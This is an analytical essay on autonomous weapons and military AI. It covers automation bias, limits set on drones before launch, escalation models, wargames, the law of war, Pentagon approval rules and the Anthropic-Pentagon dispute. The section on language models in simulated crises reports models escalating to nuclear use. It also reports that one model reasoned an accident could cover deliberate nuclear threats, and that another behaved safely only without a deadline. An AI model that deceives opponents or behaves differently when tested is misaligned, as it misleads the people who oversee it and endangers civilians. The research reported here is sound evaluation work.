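*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both on 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still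 in testing, and whether its advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving AI advice. The figure was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that people come to understand its limits as they learn more.

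The curve is plausible, but it measures willingness to change an answer, and some of those changes were corrections. Participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of five during practice, when guessing would have given 2.5, and people who are more or less guessing have good reason to take advice. When the adviser was described as well tested, participants changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI.

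The earlier survey used civilians, on the argument that they were a fair substitute for the fairly junior soldiers who would identify aircraft in a war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, tested this argument. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

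In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets were clearly less likely than civilians to switch to wrong AI advice. They did so in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for civilians. These figures seem to be shares of all trials with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age and other differences.

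Kahn and colleagues probably overstate how often people rejected right advice. They report that both groups did so in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. But they counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so a cadet who had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed may have counted as rejecting the advice. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials would have had right advice, and the researchers classed 229 trials as rejections. Since cadets got 77 percent of their practice rounds right, many of those 229 were probably cases where the cadet and the AI agreed.

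The researchers think military training and education about AI may explain the cadets' better results, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, and they may have tried harder because they were volunteers who earned a little course credit.

Other research supports that last explanation. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. Civilian experiments therefore probably exaggerate how often a trained officer would accept an obvious mistake. Such experiments are more useful for showing what makes people trust advice. For example, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the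 researchers presented the adviser as well tested, although that adviser was no more likely to be right.

War differs from these experiments in ways that could make officers do worse than the cadets. About half of the advice was wrong, and a military staff would soon stop using software that was wrong so often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. An officer who has seen 300 correct proposals in a row may well not check the next one carefully. The experiment also didn't test what happens when software fails to give a warning. That may be closer to what happened before the Minab strike, since some of the staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

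The cadets could also see the evidence, but an officer who has only an outdated record on her screen can approve the wrong building even if she is careful.

People supervising an autonomous weapon also get bored when they watch it work correctly for hours. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command: Advance Control Directives* links boredom to mind-wandering and missed signals, and suggests varying the system's tempo in simulations beforehand so that operators learn to stay alert. That might help, but it seems optimistic to expect an operator in the tenth hour of a shift to notice one wrong label among hundreds.

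### What limits can people set before launch?

People can also control a weapon by restricting what it is able to do. Suppose a defender sends out a reusable drone at six in the morning on the first day of a war. It carries four small missiles and has orders to attack landing craft off a beach, and its crew expects to lose the radio link. (All the numbers for this mission are invented.)

The crew first confines the drone to a box of sea 20 km long and 10 km wide, which keeps it away from a ferry route to the north. A landing craft that passes just outside the box will escape. The drone may misjudge its position if the enemy jams satellite navigation. If the error could be as much as 1 km, the crew has to move every edge of the box inwards by that distance, which leaves 144 of the original 200 square kilometres.

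Next, the crew sets a time limit of 90 minutes. A ship at 15 knots covers about 42 km in that time, so if the staff can confirm at launch that no civilian ship is within 42 km of the box, none travelling at that speed can reach it before the drone stops. A fast ferry at 35 knots could come from 97 km away. With a twelve-hour limit, the staff would have to account for every ship within 333 km, which is hardly possible. A time limit is also harder for an enemy to defeat than a boundary, because the drone can apply it using only its own clock. But with so short a limit, a second wave of landing craft at eight o'clock will meet no drone unless the crew sends another.

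Restricting weapons to one type of target, such as vessels shaped like landing craft, should protect fishing boats and hospital ships unless the recognition software makes a mistake. But it would also let through troops who cross on civilian ferries, as China plans to do, so the defender would have to decide beforehand whether stopping those troops is worth the risk to ordinary passengers.

The crew can also limit the number of attacks. If the drone may fire only two of its four missiles before it returns, it can destroy at most two trawlers when a fault makes it mistake them for landing craft. But if three landing craft are in the box, at least one will reach the beach. The limit applies to each drone separately, so a hundred drones with the same fault could still make 200 wrong attacks, and without radio links they can't keep a shared count.

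Finally, somebody has to choose what the drone does when its link fails. The safest default is to stop attacking and fly home. If the government calls off the attack at half past six, a drone that is out of contact won't keep following the old order. But an enemy with jammers can then stop the whole force's attack. If the drone ignores the loss of its link, jamming won't stop it, but its own government can't stop it either until the 90 minutes are over.

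As a compromise, a drone's permission to attack could expire ten minutes after its last contact. Brief jamming then wouldn't disarm the drone, but a recall could take up to ten minutes to take effect. The Department of Defense wants people to be able to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. An automatic limit like this is the only way to do that for a drone without a link.

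### Is control before launch enough?

Many military writers think people can keep control. A gunner can't recall a shell, but people still consider artillery to be under human control because the gunner chooses where and when to fire. The Modern War Institute essay *What is meaningful human control anyway* argues that the designers of an autonomous weapon also exercise control, as does the campaign planner who permits its use in a remote area. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law similarly treats control as layers of rules and procedures that people build up over time.

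Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, which armies already use and NATO has adopted. A commander sets an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide the rest. They think "meaningful human control" assumes that people will micromanage fairly simple machines, which becomes impractical as one soldier takes charge of more robots. They are right that a person who has to approve every movement of 100 drones will be overwhelmed, and will probably end up pressing buttons without the awareness that Roff and Moyes ask for.

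The main objection is that circumstances change after launch. A shell lands within a minute or two, while the gunner's information is still mostly current, but a drone may search for hours. In that time, a ferry can lose its way or the landing craft's crew can surrender. A lieutenant under mission command would notice a white flag and understand that her commander didn't want her to fire, even if her orders didn't mention white flags. A drone will detect the flag only if engineers have trained it to. Hepworth and colleagues themselves find that several principles of mission command suit machines only in some contexts.

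Spreading control over designers, planners and commanders also means that each may assume somebody else has checked. An engineer can reasonably expect the commander to keep a drone away from ferries, while the commander expects the software to recognise them.

Control before launch is probably enough for the drone with a 90-minute limit, if the staff has properly checked the surrounding sea. It gives the commander about as much control as she has over a cruise missile with a long flight. It is much too little for the same drone on a twelve-hour search near a shipping lane. To cover the beach for twelve hours, the commander could send eight drones one after another, each for 90 minutes. She could check the area again before each launch and ask whether the government still wants the attack. This would require more drones and crews, and the launch site would have to survive the morning.

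## Do these weapons make war or escalation more likely?

If a commander has to ask before each launch whether her government still wants the attack, the government has a chance to call it off. That chance matters most in a crisis, when two countries are close to war and neither knows what the other will do next. Strategists call a crisis stable if neither side thinks it would gain by attacking first.

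Day-one systems could start or widen a war in four ways. They can give a government a reason to strike first. The other side can mistake an accident for an attack. Automated forces can react to each other before people step in. And conventional strikes can threaten an enemy's nuclear forces, or the radars and satellites that warn it of a nuclear attack. Apart from the deliberate first strike, these are mostly cases of inadvertent escalation, in which actions widen a conflict without being intended to.

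### When does striking first pay?

Suppose a government values peace at 0, striking first at −20 and being struck first at −50. (The values are invented.) Striking first costs less because it destroys some of the enemy's weapons before anyone can use them. The government would prefer peace, but it fears that the enemy is about to attack. If it puts the chance at 30 percent and waits, its expected result is:

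0.30 × −50 = −15

That is better than −20, so it waits. If it puts the chance at 50 percent, waiting is worth −25 and attacking looks better. The threshold is the cost of striking first divided by the cost of being struck first:

20 ÷ 50 = 40 percent

Now suppose the government buys thousands of attack drones and keeps them in two warehouses. The enemy could destroy them all in its first salvo, so the loss from being struck first is 100. The threshold for attacking falls to 20 percent, and a level of fear that the government could tolerate before is enough to make it attack. If the enemy then builds defences that raise the loss from striking first to 60, the threshold rises to 60 percent.

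The government can also make itself safer by spreading the drones over 200 sheds. If that reduces its loss from being struck first to 25, while its loss from striking first stays at 20, the threshold rises to 80 percent. Where a government keeps its drones can therefore determine whether they make a crisis more or less stable.

The enemy makes the same calculation. Drones that can reach its airfields increase the damage it would suffer if struck first, so a smaller chance of attack is enough to make it strike first. Suppose that threshold is 20 percent, and the enemy puts the chance of an attack at 15 percent. Its satellites then photograph trucks carrying drones out of the two warehouses. The crews may only be hiding the drones, but they would also have to move them before an attack. If the enemy's estimate rises to 25 percent, it strikes. This is a good reason to have such weapons in place,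 and scattered, long before a crisis.

Speed matters even if it doesn't change what a government stands to lose. A false radar report might raise the government's estimate of the chance of attack to 50 percent. An hour of checking might bring it back to 5 percent, but a government that thinks it has only eight minutes has to act while the estimate is still 50 percent.

The model leaves out a lot. Real governments can do more than attack or wait, and they don't know the chance of an attack to the nearest 10 percent. The model also covers only wars that begin from fear of being attacked. A country that wants its neighbour's territory may attack even if it sees no such danger.

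### Accidents, chain reactions and nuclear warning

An autonomous drone on patrol might mistake another country's coast guard ship for a landing ship and sink it. The other government would know that its sailors had been killed but would be unable to inspect the drone's software. Still, governments often don't go to war over deadly accidents. The shootdowns of Iran Air Flight 655 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 killed 466 people, and neither started a war. In both cases, the governments had days or weeks to work out what had happened.

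Leaders would have no time to intervene if automated forces responded to each other directly. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a common worry about "flash wars", in which the speed of autonomous weapons causes escalation that nobody planned. CNAS (2021) warned that if combat became too fast for people to follow, they might lose control of escalation and find it harder to end the war. If each side's system takes two seconds to respond and a defence minister gets her first reliable report after ten minutes, the systems could make 300 moves before she knows about any of them.

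But a chain that long needs weapons that automatically fire back at the launcher of an incoming missile. Their fire gives the other side's machines something new to attack, and weapons near the launcher may then fire too. A ship's gun that only shoots down the missile doesn't have this effect. A country could therefore keep its fast automated defences and still break the chain by requiring a person to approve any attack on a launcher. No war is known to have started or spread through a chain of this kind.

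The risk of nuclear escalation can arise even if every weapon works perfectly. In the first hours of the war with Iran, American units disrupted Iranian communications and sensors so that aircraft could get through. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the same opening against a nuclear-armed country could disrupt a radar that both tracks aircraft and warns of nuclear missiles. Even if the attacker only wanted to protect its pilots, the defender could no longer tell whether a nuclear attack was coming and might fear losing its own nuclear weapons if it waited to use them.

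Shared networks add to the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that the Pentagon's strategy for joining up its command systems includes nuclear command and control. If conventional and nuclear forces depend on the same links, an enemy attacking them to stop a drone raid may also cut off nuclear forces. Planners can put such radars and networks on a no-strike list, but then their own aircraft have to fly past working radars.

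### Wargames with people

Because real cases are so few, researchers have used wargames. RAND, an American research institute, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and its allies all had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, has published an account of the moves.

In the wargame, China's players followed an AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players didn't understand the purpose of the move, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided to tolerate no more and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the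 first deaths of the game. China responded with a full missile attack on the allied fleets near the Senkaku Islands. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. But the most dangerous moves appear to have been human decisions. People chose to sink the submarine after losing only machines. China's players may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk, but they misjudged how many such losses the other side would accept.

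RAND thinks escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as on the allied side in its wargame. It considers the reverse most dangerous, when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack, which was roughly China's position. But the more careful allies spent much of the game responding to Chinese moves. A military may not want to be careful if it expects to lose the initiative by doing so.

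In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist and former Air Force intelligence officer, tested whether national security professionals respond differently to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. He divided 28 of them into seven teams, and each team had to plan a response after the fictional country of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. In otherwise identical scenarios, three teams heard that the aircraft was crewed and that all four people on board had died, while the others heard that it was a drone (Military Times, *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more*, 2019).

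The teams that had lost a drone responded with more restraint. In one of the crewed games, an Army colonel said that "the gloves are off". Lin-Greenberg's survey experiment on military officers also supported the result. He doesn't claim statistical proof from seven games. Even if all three crewed teams had retaliated harder than all four drone teams, chance alone would produce that ranking once in 35 tries.

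Real events fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

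These results apply when a country loses a drone, not when a drone kills people. Losing a drone provokes its owner less because no pilot dies, but if an autonomous drone sinks a crewed ship, the ship's country loses people, as it would in any other attack. Lin-Greenberg's drones also had remote pilots, so his games provide little evidence about autonomy.

Governments also use drones more readily than crewed aircraft because they risk less by doing so, Lin-Greenberg says in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. To use invented figures, if drone incidents were a fifth as likely to escalate as those involving crewed aircraft, but ten times as common, a region would see twice as many escalations as before.

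### Language models in simulated crises

Militaries already use language models to help their staffs, so researchers have started testing the models in simulated crises. A well-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for different nations, while another model simulated the consequences. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, the five models mostly chose peaceful actions, but all escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. Those models are now several generations old.

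*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a much more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

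At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only 25 percent of them. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. Their most conciliatory choice was to return to the starting line, which they did in 6.9 percent of their moves.

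All-out nuclear war occurred three times in Payne's games. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, but a random accident raised its move to the highest level. Payne had built such accidents into the games, and only the affected player was told that the move was unintended. Accidents did the most damage when a player had already escalated close to the highest level. Some models also tried to exploit accidents. In one game, Claude reasoned that its own accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats.

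GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between settings. In games without a deadline, it was cautious and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it won 75 percent of the time and crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in every game. Someone who tested it only without a deadline would have thought it was safe. Payne concedes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change.

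Payne's instructions probably account for some of the aggression. The models played leaders with assigned personalities, including one described as unpredictable. One scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. Every game also had a winner, whereas few people think a nuclear war would have one.

Later findings are less alarming. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 situations written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the leading country and some of the wording produced 9,514 questions, which each model answered five times. In the escalation questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models more often recommended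 threatening to use them, in 8 to 22 percent of answers.

A rate of 95 percent and a rate below 2 percent seem to contradict each other, but they count different things. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include at least one:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

The rest of the gap probably comes from how the studies were designed. Payne's models were trying to win a game against an opponent who was threatening them, while the benchmark's models only gave advice on one question.

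For an officer who uses such a model, its inconsistency may be a bigger problem than its average answer. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also recommended nuclear threats or use more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models often referred to those policies.

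### What can't a game show?

A wargame cannot give the probability of a war, because it starts with a crisis the organisers have already written and so leaves out all the disputes that diplomats settle before they reach that point. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder. Games also give players a strong bias towards action, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. People who have given up a day to play are unlikely to spend it waiting, though waiting is often best in a real crisis.

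Researchers can run simulations with language models thousands of times, which solves the problem of small samples, but the results show how models behave, not how governments would. An officer can ignore a model's recommendation to threaten nuclear war. To learn whether such advice changes decisions, researchers would have to compare officers who receive it with officers who don't. Even the models' own choices have rarely been compared with those of humans. In a 2024 study that did so, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a game about a US–China crisis.

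The simulations are better at finding possible failures than at estimating how often they would occur. One game in which a model treats an accident as a useful bluff shows that this can happen, but the frequency could differ in a real headquarters, with other software and people who check the output.

History also doesn't settle how dangerous a nuclear crisis is. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, which suggests that leaders are far less likely to use them than Payne's models are. But Payne points out that people can study only crises that ended without nuclear use, and the record covers just 80 years.

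### Taiwan: deterrence or provocation?

These weapons could deter an invasion by making it look likely to fail. Kathleen Hicks, who launched the Replicator drone programme, wanted China's leaders to consider the risks of aggression every morning and conclude that "today is not the day". In the first-strike model, drones that can sink an invasion fleet increase the losses China would suffer by attacking. If Taiwan has scattered the drones well, China can't prevent those losses with an opening salvo.

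The case against these weapons rests on the security dilemma, in which one side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. The Belfer Center, which supports fielding these weapons, acknowledges that Beijing could see the American build-up as provocative and speed up its own. It warns that the resulting tension could inadvertently start the war that Washington wants to prevent. Chinese planners can also infer from Taiwan's plan to make 100,000 drones a month by 2030 that an invasion would be easier before then.

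Which case is stronger depends heavily on the weapon's range. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a drone that can fly 80 km from a Taiwanese beach is almost useless for attacking China, and Beijing has little reason to fear it as a first-strike weapon. An American drone that can fly 3,700 km could hit a Chinese airfield as well as a ship, and China can't tell from the drone itself which target the Americans intend to hit.

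The Belfer Center assumes that Washington would have enough warning of a Chinese attack. Without that warning, the Americans would struggle to get their drones into position. But rushing thousands of long-range drones to Japan or the Philippines after a warning could convince Beijing that an attack was coming.

RAND's wargame suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because a country that risks its own sailors has more reason to fight if someone attacks them. But RAND also found that allies might not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment. A mix of crewed and uncrewed forces is probably sensible, with some people stationed close enough to the drones that an attack on the drones might also hit them.

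The deterrence case is stronger for short-range drones that Taiwan hides long before a crisis. China is already building drones for an assault, so the arms race would continue even if Taiwan had none. The worry about provocation applies much more to long-range weapons, especially those that arrive during a crisis.

### What could rivals agree on?

A hotline lets leaders ask what happened before they respond. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can't stop an exchange that lasts ten seconds, but it may stop people from escalating in response. If it lowers a government's estimate of the chance of attack from 45 percent to 35 percent, the government in the first version of the model drops back below its threshold.

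A government that calls to say its drones attacked by accident needs the other side to believe it, but a government that had attacked on purpose would also claim an accident. The caller could support its claim by recalling the rest of its drones while the other side watches, or by handing over a recording. If the drones have no radio link, it can't recall them, but it can at least say when their time limit runs out.

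Advance notice can prevent some false alarms. If Taiwan announces that 500 drones will fly off its east coast on Tuesday, a Chinese radar crew has an innocent explanation for what it sees. Diplomats call this kind of notice a confidence-building measure, meaning a step that reduces risk through openness without limiting weapons. But an exercise can also hide preparations for an attack, and a country that relies on surprise won't announce where it keeps its drones.

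Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft would fill a gap. In 1972, American and Soviet naval officers agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other, on the assumption that a person was in charge on board. If a Chinese drone boat and a Taiwanese one collide during a blockade, nobody on board can apologise over the radio. Lin-Greenberg cites earlier research warning that vague policies on responding to a rival's drones could cause misunderstandings and escalation. Governments could agree on minimum distances, a signal that identifies the owner, a radio channel that a person answers, and a ban on automatic fire at another country's drones in peacetime.

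Both sides can check whether such rules are followed. A camera can show that a boat came within 200 metres, but not whether software or a person was steering it. Arms inspectors once used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable test exists for AI. A software update could also make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous after the inspectors had left. A treaty that limited autonomy would therefore be much harder to verify than one about behaviour at sea.

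Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions has the widest support. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons. Such a pledge is easy to make and nobody can inspect it, but each government has its own reasons to keep it, since few leaders want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them. Leaders may also be tempted to automate, however. Payne cites experiments which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system backs it, because the leader has less power to back down.

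The pledges also leave out the software that advises the leader. James Johnson, then at the Middlebury Institute, argued in 2020 that using AI to support strategic decisions would be fundamentally destabilising because it would replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. That seems too sweeping for a program that only translates an intercepted message, but it is a fair warning about one that recommends a response, given how often the models in the benchmark changed their answers. A staff that uses such a program anyway should ask it the same question several times and tell the leader how often the answers disagreed.

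## Who must approve their use, and what does the law require?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the ordinary law of war applies to every attack with any weapon. Governments add their own procedures for approving weapons. In 2026 the United States tried to speed up its procedures, and Britain considered letting some weapons choose their own targets.

### What an attacker must do

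The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but most governments accept its basic rules on attacks as customary law that binds every country.

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objects. Shelling a whole town because a headquarters is somewhere in it breaks this rule. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. There is no legal formula for this comparison, and commanders are judged by what they could reasonably have expected beforehand.

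The third duty is to take precautions. Planners must do everything feasible to make sure that a target is military, as Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* explains. The UN mission found that the United States had failed to do this in Minab. Planners must also choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Commanders keep these duties whatever technology they use, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

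Suppose an officer sends a drone to spend an hour searching 10 km of road for rocket launchers. She doesn't know how many launchers are there, if any.

Distinction is fairly easy to satisfy in this case, because a rocket launcher is a military object wherever it stands, and the law doesn't require her to know which one the drone will hit. It is much harder to satisfy if she tells the drone to attack trucks, because a truck is a military target only if it helps the enemy's war effort, which a camera often can't show. The software can also misidentify what it sees. Under the protocol, an attacker who is in doubt must treat a person as a civilian, but the text doesn't give a percentage for how much doubt is too much. Engineers partly answer that legal question for her when they set the software's alert threshold.

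Proportionality is harder to judge. If nine out of ten launchers on this road stand in empty fields, and the tenth is beside a block of flats where a strike would kill 20 civilians, each strike would kill two civilians on average. The officer might accept that average if the launchers are firing at a city, but she would probably hold fire if she could see that the target was the launcher beside the flats. Lawyers disagree about whether the "attack" they have to judge is the launch of the drone or each strike it makes. If it is each strike, a tolerable average can't justify the one beside the flats. The officer can avoid the problem by excluding the area around the flats from the drone's search box, but then the drone won't hit the launcher there.

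Before launch, the commander should take precautions such as checking recent pictures of the road and considering a shorter search. A drone without a radio link can't be called off, but that doesn't by itself make it illegal, because the law requires only feasible precautions. However, if a drone controlled through an optical fibre could have done the same job, she will find it harder to explain why she chose one that couldn't be called off.

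The drones proposed for the outer zone off Taiwan would attack any ship they found. This may well be lawful if the staff has good evidence that only the invasion fleet is there. If ordinary ferries are still sailing through, it looks much more like an indiscriminate attack, such as shelling a whole town.

### Reviewing the weapon itself

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a country that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a specific military target. The United States isn't bound by the article but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

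A legal review of a weapon doesn't approve any particular attack. Lawyers might find that a drone is lawful over open sea but not in a shipping lane, and that finding protects people only if it reaches the crew that sets the drone's search area. Lawyers also can't say whether troops can aim the drone properly unless testers have measured how often it mistakes a ferry for a landing ship.

Governments rarely publish these reviews. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that states should have to show, in a way others can verify, that their use of AI targeting is lawful, and that companies should give them the information they need to do so. That is a reasonable demand months after a strike on a school, but it is harder to meet before a war because a published review could reveal to the enemy the conditions in which the weapon is unreliable.

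### Which American weapons need senior approval?

The U.S. Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment, that it stays within its intended time and area, and that its tests were realistic.

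Semi-autonomous weapons, including the Tomahawk and probably LUCAS, are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised local defences such as Patriot and Aegis, supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles against objects, and weapons that apply non-lethal, non-physical force to objects, for example by jamming them. The services must still test exempt weapons and have lawyers examine them. An American version of the drones for Taiwan's outer zone would need the full review.

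Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy's 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but the legal review is still required. A waiver makes sense if an invasion fleet is about to sail and a useful drone needs only a signature to enter service. It makes much less sense for drones that have been in storage for two years, since the department could have reviewed them in that time. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* now requires notice of such waivers.

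It isn't clear how often anyone has used this process. Around the time of the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense quoted a statement that implied no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Either no programme had been autonomous and lethal enough to need it, or any that were had received waivers. Later Pentagon statements were vaguer, and according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has still disclosed little about which weapons the policy has affected.

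### The rewrite that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text was apparently still in force. The Pentagon could have finished the update without announcing it, as it did with its targeting guidance in April.

Trump's order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also calls for yearly reviews of the directive. He wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also wants military AI to be reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Nobody can do either with a drone that has no communications link, so taken literally, the definition would require officials to restrict some of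 the weapons the military most wants for a jammed battlefield.

Senator Gallego, who questioned the rewrite, objects to haste on practical grounds. If an American drone kills people in an allied country, that country's government may close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy who knows this has a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. Short-range American drones need allied launch sites in the Pacific, so losing those sites after a single incident could keep more drones out of the war than a careful review would.

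Some senators want to put parts of the policy into law, which a defence secretary can't rewrite in 90 days. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would give some of the directive's testing rules legal force. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted much of the Coons and Reed language on 10 June, but also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Senators can consistently want both more autonomous weapons and stricter tests for them, but the testing will need funding.

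### How much faster can approval get?

The Pentagon said in a January 2026 memo that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as quoted by KJZZ. That memo mostly sets out priorities. A memo on counter-drone weapons, which Hegseth signed on 28 September, affects approvals more directly.

Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, won't face extensive review. If another service has already cleared the same equipment for the same use, officials must draw on that service's paperwork. They must also issue interim or conditional approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. If an official hasn't answered a request within 30 days, the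 applicant must tell Hegseth's office.

Several safeguards remain. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, rules out breaking the law or compromising public safety. It also doesn't change the existing rules on when troops may use counter-drone weapons. A service may skip a repeat safety review only if no material change has created a new risk. The 10 days don't start until the lawyers have the necessary information, so the lawyers can wait for missing test results.

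Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must now record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". The version she describes, dated 5 November, also sends finished legal reviews through the counter-drone task force's own legal adviser. A refusal needs a signed explanation, but neither ExecutiveGov nor the Pentagon's announcement mentions one for an approval. An official with a doubtful case will therefore see that approving it is less trouble than refusing it.

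Reusing approvals is mostly sensible. If lawyers have cleared an interceptor for one desert base, a second team doesn't need to repeat their work for a similar base 100 km away. A jammer cleared for a desert base would need separate consideration beside a civilian airport, and the memo accounts for this by limiting reuse to the same use. It is less clear whether an approval should carry over to retrained software, because it would take a fresh test to find out whether the new version creates a new risk. An official who assumes it doesn't may pass on one mistake to every base that copies the approval.

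The memo covers defences against drones, not drones that search for people or vehicles to attack. Speed is justified for those defences because a base without a working counter-drone weapon may lose soldiers on the first morning. Applying the same deadlines to attack drones would be a mistake because they have far more opportunities to hit civilians.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

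Private companies can also refuse to let a military use their software in certain weapons. During talks over a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses". In February 2026 he designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage.

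Anthropic argues that current AI models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. The Pentagon responds that a private company shouldn't constrain military action. It also fears that restricted software could fail during an operation, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

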